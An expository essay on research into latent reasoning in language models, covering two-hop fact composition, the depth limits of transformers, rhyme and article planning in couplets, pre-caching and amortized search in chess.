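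Another Anthropic experiment shows why representing a result and using it are different conditions. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the direction for "Spanish" was active whatever task the researchers gave the model. When they swapped it for the direction for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The same swap had no effect when they asked the model to continue the passage, which it still did in fluent Spanish. A probe would have found "Spanish" during both tasks, even though only the answer about the author depended on that direction.

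### Facts that the model learned separately

Interventions are laborious, so many researchers have instead asked models two-step questions and counted correct answers. They call these two-hop questions and call the unstated middle term, such as Texas, the bridge. Models can often recall each fact separately but still fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a paper from August 2026, summarises earlier work in which networks often retrieved the right bridge but did not use it in their higher layers.

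Correct answers are ambiguous too, because the model may have seen the beginning and end of the chain together. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "United States" because those words often appear in text about her. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, dealt with this by removing questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. But searching a whole training corpus reliably is hard.

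Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by making up the facts. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 pairs, the training data also included a two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243, the training data included only the separate facts, and they kept the two-hop questions for the test.

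The models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them in writing, but when they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. One possible reason was the order of the layers. A forward pass can't use Hay to look up a city if the city lookup happens in layer 10 and Hay isn't computed until layer 20. But if the facts were spread evenly, about half the chains would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should have been around 50%. The researchers also forced the order by training the marriages into the lower layers of Llama and the birthplaces into higher ones. Neither this nor training the activations to represent the bridge helped.

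The same kind of model sometimes succeeded when one of the facts was real. For example, the researchers taught Llama that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and it already knew that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled the new fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered the two-hop question correctly without written steps about 20% of the time. If it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, and recalling one was independent of recalling the other, it would have answered correctly about 64% of the time (0.99 × 0.65). So it combined them in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

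That 20% is stronger evidence of an intermediate step than a much higher score on questions about real people, because nobody had written down who created Nadia's favourite language. Llama also beat chance on two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The training-document result is weaker evidence, since Balesni and colleagues note that the model could have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing. They don't know why the models can combine an invented fact with a real one but fail to combine two invented facts learned separately. They suspect that training on "Russ is married to Hay" gives the network a representation of Hay that works for producing the name but not for looking up further facts. A name like Scala, which the model has seen in many contexts, may not have that problem.

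### Later models

Models have since become considerably better at this. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions that link facts nobody would normally mention together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. The results, in per cent correct without any written steps, included these:

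| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

All the models were at or near chance on four steps. There is a small risk that Gemini's scores are too high, because its reasoning mode can't be switched off. Greenblatt marked a response wrong if it came back with any reasoning, but some reasoning may have gone unreported.

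In 2023 Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts in this way, and proposed two test questions. One asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. The other asks which element's atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead. Opus 4.5 got it wrong every time, while Gemini got it right in 80% of attempts. A network can look up the two numbers in the first question in parallel, but in the second it has to add two numbers before it can look up the element.

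The ability takes a great deal of training to appear. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, named someone else born in the same year as each, and asked when one of these other people was born. No model reliably scored above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Llama 3 8B, which is about the same size, did better than chance on two-hop questions with the facts in the prompt, so size can't be the whole explanation.

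### How many steps fit into one forward pass

A network can take only a limited number of sequential steps in one forward pass, however well it is trained. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so the network has to compute a result in a later layer than any result it depends on. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the forward pass to a circuit. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider, because there are more positions to process at once, but no deeper. The circuit gets deeper only when the model writes a token and feeds it back in.

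Greenblatt found that adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after a question raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-step problems and from 18% to 34% on three-step problems. The added numbers carried no information about the problem and added no layers to the network, so they can only have helped by allowing more computation in parallel.

Keeping track of five objects while somebody shuffles them is the standard example of a problem that needs depth. Suppose five cups hold a coin, a key, a ring, a stone and a button, in that order. You swap the contents of cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 5 and 3, then 1 and 3. The coin goes from cup 1 to 2, then 5, then 3, and back to 1. The obvious method is to update the arrangement after each swap, which takes one sequential step per swap.

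It is faster to combine the swaps in pairs. The first two together move the contents of cup 1 to cup 5, cup 2 to cup 1, and cup 5 to cup 2, whatever the cups hold. You can work out the combined effect of the last two at the same time, then combine the two results. Four swaps take two rounds of combining, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that language models trained on this task learn a very similar method. Some also narrow down the answer by checking whether the number of swaps is even or odd, because each case can produce only half of the 120 possible arrangements.

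Even the faster method needs more rounds as the shuffle gets longer, and a network has a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe what this means for transformers in general. Let n be the length of the input:

| Written steps before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every length |
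| About log n | Perhaps slightly more, but no known reasoning problem where this helps |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including following the shuffle |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The first row excludes shuffles of unlimited length only if a certain conjecture is true. The circuits belong to a class called TC⁰, whose gates can compute "and", "or", "not" and majority votes over any number of inputs. Following the shuffle is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, and the conjecture is that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. Nearly all specialists believe this, but nobody had proved it when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote. The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer. They show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

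The shuffle becomes easy when the model writes out its steps. In the version in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the model writes the whole arrangement after each swap, so each new token requires only a small update to what it has already written. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that shallow networks could learn such tasks with written steps, but that without them a network had to be very deep or failed altogether.

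He and colleagues tested this on small transformers, mostly with four layers, using sequences of 8 to 128 moves. Each move rearranged five objects in one of 60 ways, so a random guess at the final arrangement would be right one time in 60. Models that wrote down the current arrangement after every move solved sequences of every length. Models that answered immediately did well on short sequences but fell to chance on long ones, though deeper networks could handle longer sequences before failing. Models that wrote fewer steps than there were moves couldn't solve the task.

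The limit on depth does not explain every failure on unwritten steps. Large models have far more than four layers, yet Greenblatt found that they performed at chance on four-step questions. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 got more than 75% of four-step questions right. The model evidently had enough depth, and the difficulty was retrieving facts from its weights at the right moment. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the theory lets inputs grow without limit, while real models have a maximum context length. A million swaps need only twenty rounds, so a theorem about unlimited inputs may have little bearing on the problems people actually set.

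### The constant-time argument

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues used the limit to argue against reasoning in language models more generally. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes them as saying that a system that takes constant time over each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". The underlying idea is reasonable, because a correct method for following a shuffle takes longer for a thousand swaps than for ten, so a system that takes the same time for both can't be using that method on both.

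The time per token increases as the text gets longer, because attention has to process more earlier tokens. But the number of layers is constant, which is enough for the argument.

The usual reply is that computation time is constant per token but not per answer. Suppose a network has 100 layers. If it answers with a single token, it can run at most 100 layers in sequence. If it first writes 10,000 tokens, each one goes back into the first layer, and the limit rises to 10,000 × 100, or one million layers. A model that writes more on harder problems can therefore spend more time on them, as McCoy and colleagues saw o1-preview do on unusual tasks.

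The extra tokens help only if they carry information from the working. Writing "let me think" a thousand times would take as long as recording a thousand arrangements, but it wouldn't help the model follow the shuffle, and He and colleagues prove a general version of this for any text that doesn't depend on the working. The reply therefore succeeds only where the answer depends on what the model wrote, and that dependence has to be tested separately.

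A model that needs its own notes can still meet the independence requirement, because it produces the notes itself. It doesn't matter for this requirement whether an intermediate result is in the activations or on the page. Kambhampati might object that such a model isn't reasoning "on its own", but we wouldn't say this of a person who does long division on paper.

Anyone who gives this reply has to concede that, if the conjecture is true, a single forward pass can't follow a correct method on shuffles of every length. Past some length, a model that has to answer at once must be guessing, remembering or exploiting some regularity in the questions. This limits how far the model can reason, and people have a limit too. Someone who loses track of the cups after thirty swaps may still have followed the first four correctly, and the inference from Dallas to Austin takes only two steps. Maar and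 colleagues make a similar point about planning, that choosing a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it may take little enough computation to fit comfortably within the limit.

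## Representing a later goal and preparing for it

A poet who picks a rhyme before writing the line has to keep that last word in mind and choose the earlier words to fit it. Researchers looking for this in language models divide it into two parts. In forward planning, the model forms an early representation that causes a particular later output. In backward planning, it chooses the words in between so that they lead up to that output. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the first line largely determines how the second has to end but leaves its beginning open.

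### A rabbit before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

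When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing more than the last word. The "rabbit" features had been strengthening other features that represent comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable.

The researchers could also make the model aim for an arbitrary word. In 25 randomly selected poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot couplet, such interventions worked only at the line break.

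In these examples Haiku was planning both forward and backward. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features. Haiku is also a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. Later researchers devised their own tests for open-weight models. Their conclusions range from planning in every model tested to planning in almost none.

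### Planning or improvising

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, wanted a test that would work on any text. They say a model is planning for a later token, the goal, if one of its features meets two conditions. First, the feature must encode the goal, meaning that the goal is among the ten or so tokens the feature promotes most strongly. Second, suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one other token before the goal, and remove the goal from the output. If suppressing the feature makes a difference only just before the goal appears, they call the behaviour improvisation.

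Haiku's "rabbit" features would pass this test at the word "like", because suppressing them makes the model write "a" instead, changes the words that follow, and removes "rabbit". They wouldn't pass at "His", because the model starts the line with "His hunger was" with or without the suppression.

Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, completed the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani and colleagues found no features that met both conditions at any point in the line. Some features responded to sounds, and others to phrases about compulsion, such as "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last word. The model seems to have improvised, producing "habit" because it suited both the sound and the theme.

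The same model did sometimes plan when writing code. Of 60 short Python problems it could solve, it planned on 13 and improvised on 11, and the researchers couldn't classify the other 36. One problem was to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which Python calls item 1 because it counts from zero. Before the model wrote a comma, a feature promoting the later "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never specified how to sort the list.

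A model can also plan badly. The version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction tuning solved all 11 problems on which the tuned version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version planned. One problem it failed asked for the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The untuned model had features for the "2" in this formula, but also for a minus sign from an incorrect formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. A criterion based only on correct answers would have missed this case of planning.

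The 36 unclassified problems show how hard the test is to apply. Often, either the supposed goal was already in the prompt, so the model might have been copying it, or suppressing the feature turned the output into gibberish. Failing the test is also weak evidence that the model had no plan. The test requires a feature that encodes a particular word, so a model that had planned a rhyming sound but not yet a word could fail it.

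### Changing the rhyme from the end of the first line

Maar and colleagues looked for the sound. To turn rhymes with "sick" into rhymes with "pain", for example, one averages the activations over many first lines with each ending and takes the difference:

v = 1.5 × (average for "-ain" lines − average for "-ick" lines)

The researchers used 85 lines for each sound, added v to the activations at a single token at the end of a new first line, and let the model write the second line. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma2 9B would normally write that the house stood for years, "enduring every trick". With v added, it favoured "enduring sun and rain". The researchers found that a multiplier slightly above 1 made the effect more consistent.

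Maar and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, and could steer all of them towards a new rhyme in this way. Most of the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed correctly without steering. The researchers count this as forward planning.

To test for backward planning, they delete the first line and the last word of the second, then ask the model to fill in the missing word. The prompt then contains no line to rhyme with. If the model still picks a word with the right sound more often than chance, the words before it must favour that sound. For instance, "And stood for years, enduring sun and" leads naturally to "rain". All 23 models beat chance. Lines the models had written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as their ordinary lines led to the original one.

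The poem's topic might explain the better-than-chance results on the ordinary lines. A first line that ends in "night" is often about the night, so the second line may mention the stars, which makes "light" more likely even if the model hasn't prepared for a rhyme. The steered lines are evidence against this explanation, since the first line stays the same while the rhyme changes. They don't rule it out completely, because an average over lines ending in "night" and "light" may contain some of their meaning as well as their sound.

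These models seem to prepare for a sound more than for a specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light", which rhyme, they could change the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Haiku, by contrast, had features for the specific word "rabbit". Maar and colleagues suspect that planning for a specific word emerges in larger models.

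### Words that make the goal more likely

Hanna and Ameisen think that planning, unlike merely having an answer ready, affects the words a model writes before the answer. When a model reads "The capital of Texas", it may already represent Austin, and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was. For this to be planning, the representation of Austin would also have to cause the model to write words that prepare for "Austin".

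The simplest example is "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". The model has to write the article before the noun, but the noun determines which article is correct. The two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen-3 family always wrote "a". Qwen-3 14B, which has 14 billion weights, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

Inside Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article before the noun, and they strengthened features for saying "an". Deleting the "accountant" features made "an" less probable. When a model had got the article wrong, making such features five times as strong greatly increased the probability of "an", even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. Strengthening random features didn't help. These interventions had almost no effect where the right article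 was "a", perhaps because "a" is the default and the model needs the noun features only to produce "an".

There are two ways to explain this without planning. The features for "accountant" might promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by holding all the other features fixed, so that the "accountant" features could act only directly on the output, and most of the effect disappeared. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that can't easily explain a similar result for "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model should write "is 1". Smaller models could do this subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

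Maar and colleagues found the same kind of preparation elsewhere. When they steered models from "an eye" towards "a heart" at the end of a question, the article tended to change as well as the noun in all 23 models. They also asked Gemma3 27B how many keys were left after someone lost 4 out of 7. It normally answered that there "are 3". Steering it towards "1" at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the answer themselves, the model never continued with "1", so the verb alone didn't explain the change in number.

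Couplets were harder for Qwen-3. Hanna and Ameisen tested 985 first lines, and Qwen-3 14B produced an exact rhyme for about 60% of them. At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they were planning ahead. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed more than random sampling would explain.

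Steering the model towards a new rhyme changed the words in the second line, but the new words didn't lead up to that rhyme. The researchers took the original second line and the steered one, removed the last word from each, and had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had been leading up to the rhyme, the model should have produced it more often there than after the original line, but it produced the rhyme about equally often after both.

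The activations suggest that Qwen-3 writes most of the second line with little planning. Features that detect the approaching end of the line then make the model attend to the end of the first line, where it gets the sound it needs for the rhyme. Strengthening those features too early made most of the models rhyme more than two tokens ahead of time, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

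Qwen-3 14B showed hints of preparing for a later word. In a minority of couplets, it had a feature for a specific word such as "night" shortly before it wrote a phrase such as "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features while the model continued children's stories, it sometimes adapted the preceding words to suit the target word, as in "recurring dream". But only about 10% of its outputs contained the target word, made sense and showed this adaptation.

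Both teams tested Qwen-3 14B on couplets, but Maar and colleagues found backward planning where Hanna and Ameisen found little. The most likely explanation is that Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive. It removes the first line and switches off the steering, so even a slight bias towards the rhyme in the remaining words can produce an above-chance result. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in the prompt and steered the model strongly towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the words in between. The two results are compatible if the wording of Qwen-3's lines is slightly biased towards their rhymes.

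### Looking back at the rhyme word

Steering a model at the last word of the first line may also fail to show whether it plans its rhymes. The activations at "brick" presumably encode how the word sounds whether or not the model is planning, so altering them may be much like replacing the word in the text. That would change the rhyme just as easily in a model that picks it only at the end of the second line as in one that plans it from the start.

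The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. They first trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line. At the line break, these probes did far better than similar probes trained to predict words eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, which did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Information about the rhyme was generally easier to read in larger models.

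They then tested whether the models used it. In one experiment, they ran a model on a first line ending in "a sudden sense of fright" and on the same line with "fear" in place of "fright". They copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". They did this with five pairs of lines and took 20 samples for each.

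In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activations at the line break in the best layer produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. Because the test used only five pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. In the other 13 models, copying the line break's activations in every layer produced the new rhyme no more than 7% of the time. Copying the last word's activations in every layer produced it 76% of the time in Qwen3-32B and 75% in Llama-3.1-70B. So the larger of those models had readable information about the rhyme at the line break, but took the rhyme from the last word.

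In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the components that copy information from one token's position to another. Applying the same change through only those five heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time.

Patching shows that altering the line break can change the rhyme, but as Ma and Rui acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the model relies on the line break when nobody interferes. Maar and colleagues have evidence that it does. Gemma3 27B still rhymed and planned well when they prevented it from attending to the last word of the first line while it wrote the second, and also when they blocked the line break instead. It did badly when they blocked both. The model evidently keeps the rhyme in both places and can use either.

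### Why the verdicts differ

The table gives the test that each team used and its verdict.

| Study | What the test requires | Couplets | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Changing features for the last word at the line break changes the line | Claude 3.5 Haiku plans, with features found in about half of the poems | Not part of this test |
| Nainani and colleagues | A feature encodes the later word, and suppressing it changes the words before and removes the goal | Gemma-2-2B improvises | It plans on 13 of 60 coding problems |
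| Maar and colleagues | Steering at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, and the words in between favour it | All 23 models plan | All 23 adjust "a" or "an" |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes the later word and also causes words that prepare for it | Larger Qwen-3 models plan forward but hardly backward | Qwen-3 14B plans for "an accountant" |
| Ma and Rui | Replacing the activations at the line break changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B, of 14 models, has a planning site there | Not tested |

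The teams disagree much less about what happens inside the networks than about what to call it. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and Ma and Rui also found that changing the last word of the first line worked in most models. One team counts success at either position as evidence of planning, while the other focuses on the line break and uses "planning site" only for a position where the activations drive the rhyme.

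Whether a model is planning shouldn't depend on where it stores the rhyme. A person can leave the first line on the page, glance back at "brick" before writing each new word, and still choose every word to suit the rhyme. A model that attends to the last word of the first line throughout the second may be doing the same. A criterion that required the rhyme to be stored at the line break would also fail the independence requirement, since a poet's brain has no line-break token. Finding the rhyme stored at the line break is still evidence that the model has carried it forward, and that evidence is harder to get from the word "brick".

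Ma and Rui's result for Gemma-3-27B is good evidence of forward planning, but they didn't measure whether the earlier words in the line led up to the new rhyme. A model could therefore pass their test by writing an arbitrary line and ending it with the stored rhyme. The regeneration test is more relevant to backward planning, but it doesn't distinguish looking back at "brick" from storing a rhyme at the line break.

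That test leaves open how much preparation is enough. Suppose a line written without regard to the rhyme would lead to a suitable last word 5% of the time, and a model's actual lines do so 8% of the time. The model has prepared for the rhyme, but only slightly. A poet who writes "enduring sun and" has almost settled the last word before reaching it. Even models with a billion weights plan their couplets if any reliable increase counts, but there is far less evidence of planning if the earlier words have to make the goal much more likely. Haiku's comparison with a starving rabbit is persuasive, but it is one of a handful of examples.

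### Predicting a response before it begins

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied a much looser criterion to whole responses. They trained probes on a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict features of the coming response, such as its length. If a probe does better than a trivial guess, they conclude that the model is planning its response.

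How much a model's activations reveal about distant tokens depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that in one artificial task the activations mainly carried information about the next few tokens, while in path-finding they carried a good deal about tokens further away.

Hanna and Ameisen object that output can be predictable without being planned. If a program counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict what it will print many steps from now, but the program only has to add two each time. The same applies to response length. A request for a proof tends to get a long answer and a request for a capital city a short one, so a probe could predict length well from the kind of request alone.

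They tested the objection on one of the tasks from that work. The model read the first sentence of a children's story and had to add a sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well in Llama-3 8B, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers then copied the last token's activations, in every layer, between two prompts that led to different animals. If those activations had already determined that the animal would be a fox, copying them should have put a fox in the other story. The animal carried over less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and in most cases the other story's animal didn't change at all.

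This is a good argument against treating the probe's success as proof of a plan. The model may still have had a plan, since it might have stored its choice of animal at several positions and the experiment replaced only one. But the sentences give little sign of preparation. In one, "a small, curious fox" enters a garage, and "small" and "curious" would suit a mouse or a kitten just as well.

### Computing something now for use later

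Information about later words can also be present because it helps with the current one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In "pre-caching", the network computes something because it will help with a later token, even though it is useless for the next one. In "breadcrumbs", the information most useful for the next token also happens to be useful for later ones.

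It may seem odd that training on next-token prediction could produce pre-caching at all. But later tokens attend to the activations at earlier ones, so a calculation at token 5 can affect the predictions at tokens 6, 7 and beyond. If ℓ₅ is the penalty for the prediction made at token 5, ordinary training adjusts the calculation there to reduce

ℓ₅ + ℓ₆ + … + ℓₙ

The training objective therefore rewards a network for preparing for later tokens, even though each term concerns only a single next token. Wu and colleagues devised "myopic" training, which adjusts the calculation at token 5 to reduce ℓ₅ alone. A myopically trained network can still benefit from breadcrumbs, but the training does not reward pre-caching. The difference in performance between this network and an ordinary one measures how much pre-caching helps.

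They first tried a task that they had designed to require it. At each step n, a small network reads a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 0 or 1, and has to output

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

The correct output is the current number when the switch is off, but when it is on, the network needs the sines of ten times each of the last ten numbers. Calculating and saving each sine as its number arrives is easier than calculating them all at once, although the network never needs that sine for the current output. Networks with ordinary training learned to do this. With the switch on 30% of the time, their error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic training and 1.26 for a program that always outputs zero.

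Myopic training made predictions only slightly worse on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The average penalty per token was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, which means the correct token typically got a probability of about 3.8% and 3.3% respectively. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens had a penalty of 5.33, or a probability of about 0.5%. The myopic network thus kept about 94% of the benefit of having a context, so breadcrumbs explain nearly all of that benefit in models of this size.

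The gap widened as model size increased, up to 2.8 billion weights. Even the largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading models, so we can't tell from this experiment how much those pre-cache.

Evidence that a feature is used for backward planning can also be evidence against pre-caching, which requires a representation to be of no use for the next token. The "accountant" features in Qwen-3 help the model choose "an" as the next token, which is why Hanna and Ameisen count them as planning. By the standard of Wu and colleagues, they could be breadcrumbs. Haiku's "rabbit" features are a better candidate for pre-caching, since they were active at the line break but made little difference until the fourth word.

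Hanna and Ameisen suggest why backward planning might develop late. They build on Bachmann and Nagarajan's point that a network being trained to predict text always receives the true preceding text. If the network fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict, so the network gets only the article wrong. With reinforcement learning on the model's own output, a bad early choice can spoil everything that follows, so there may be more pressure to plan. Hanna and Ameisen haven't tested this idea, and all their experiments used models with no more than 32 billion weights.

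### Whether preparing for one word is planning

The model plans in the less demanding sense, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call lookahead. It has to work out "accountant" before it can correctly choose "an", just as a traveller has to know where the roads end before choosing the first turn. A more demanding notion of planning involves simulating possible futures and evaluating them, which the model could produce these results without doing.

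The criterion excludes word-count models and Block's table. A word-count model might print "an" because "an" often followed "records is" in its corpus, but it has no representation of "accountant" that someone could suppress. Block's table contains finished replies, so no part of it represents the last word and shapes the others. But a very simple program can meet the criterion. It could pick a rhyme for "grab it" from a dictionary and then build the line backwards, choosing each word from those that often come before the next. The rhyme would cause both the ending and the words that lead up to it. Some people will say that this program plans its line, while others will conclude that planning requires more.

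Similarly, people don't deliberate about whether to say "a" or "an", yet psychologists who study speech describe speakers as planning words ahead. We should count this as planning in Qwen-3 14B if we count it in people, and give little weight to a model's success with articles if we think the process is too automatic to count.

Success at one of these tasks also doesn't establish a general ability to plan. Qwen-3 14B prepares for "an accountant" but hardly for a rhyme, and it is much less reliable with the Spanish articles "el" and "la". In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carry most of the information about the planned rhyme, but Maar and colleagues found that these heads contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the situations that matter most for reducing their training loss.

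We usually expect a system with a goal to keep pursuing it when blocked, as a rat does when it finds another route to its food. Hanna and Ameisen ran something close to a detour test by forcing the wrong article on their models. Even the best models then wrote the intended noun next in only 30% to 40% of cases, producing phrases like "a accountant". A more flexible planner could have kept both the goal and the grammar by writing "a qualified accountant", but the test counted only the next word. When the researchers forced the wrong verb in the problem about dogs, small models still gave the correct number. Qwen-3 14B, which had prepared for the answer better than the small models, often changed its number to agree with the verb.

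Haiku's features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before it began the line, and when researchers suppressed one, the model wrote a sensible line leading to the other. This is more flexible than storing a single ending, but it doesn't show that the model worked out what line each word would lead to or which line would be better. It could have just used whichever word was more strongly active.

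## Comparing alternative actions before choosing

A poet choosing between "rabbit" and "habit" to complete a couplet can imagine a line for each and compare them. This is a form of search. A system searches when it proposes several possible actions, predicts the result of each, evaluates those results, and chooses an action because of how they compare. The search is counterfactual because most of the predicted results belong to actions the system never takes.

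Suppose a driver wants to get from home to the station. Roads lead from home to the bridge (2 minutes), the market (3 minutes) and the quarry (1 minute). The station is another 7 minutes from the bridge and 4 minutes from the market, and the quarry is a dead end. A search goes like this:

1. Propose: go to the bridge, the market or the quarry.
2. Predict: the bridge leads to the station after 9 minutes in total, the market after 7, and the quarry never does.
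3. Evaluate: arriving sooner is better, and not arriving is worst.
4. Choose: go to the market.

Search requires comparing options as well as looking ahead. A driver heading for the station who always takes the shortest next road can end up in a quarry, because he doesn't look ahead. A traveller who finds the way to the coast by tracing a single road back from it looks ahead but compares nothing. That method isn't enough when two routes reach the station, because tracing one of them back doesn't show which is faster.

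The definition meets the independence requirement, since it doesn't mention tokens or neurons. It excludes Block's table, which finds a stored reply without predicting what the reply would lead to. It is also stricter than the test that Nainani and colleagues applied to rhymes, which requires the model to represent one later word but doesn't require alternatives. But an ordinary satnav meets the definition because it searches, so anyone who thinks a satnav doesn't plan will need to add further conditions.

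### Searching now and having searched before

If the driver makes the same trip every day, she will soon turn towards the market without thinking about the bridge. Her choice still reflects the comparison she made on the first day, but she no longer compares the routes. Similarly, a network can learn the results of earlier searches during training and then act without searching.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the scores that Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, gives to moves. Stockfish searches through possible continuations to estimate the chance of winning after a given move. The researchers used it to score every legal move in the positions from 10 million online games. Their largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess,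 which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data.

When several moves all looked certain to win, the network tended to switch between different ways of winning and sometimes failed to win. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. A player following one plan for checkmate wouldn't switch like this, but the behaviour was partly due to the training scores, which gave checkmate in three moves and checkmate in five the same 100% chance of winning.

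Ruoss and colleagues describe their system as playing without explicit search, but it meets part of the definition: it proposes, evaluates and chooses by scoring every legal move and playing the one with the highest score. It doesn't work out the position that each move leads to. Another version does, by trying each legal move on a copy of the board and scoring the resulting position from the opponent's side. By the four-step definition, that is a search one move deep. It is therefore more useful to ask how far ahead a system searches than whether it searches.

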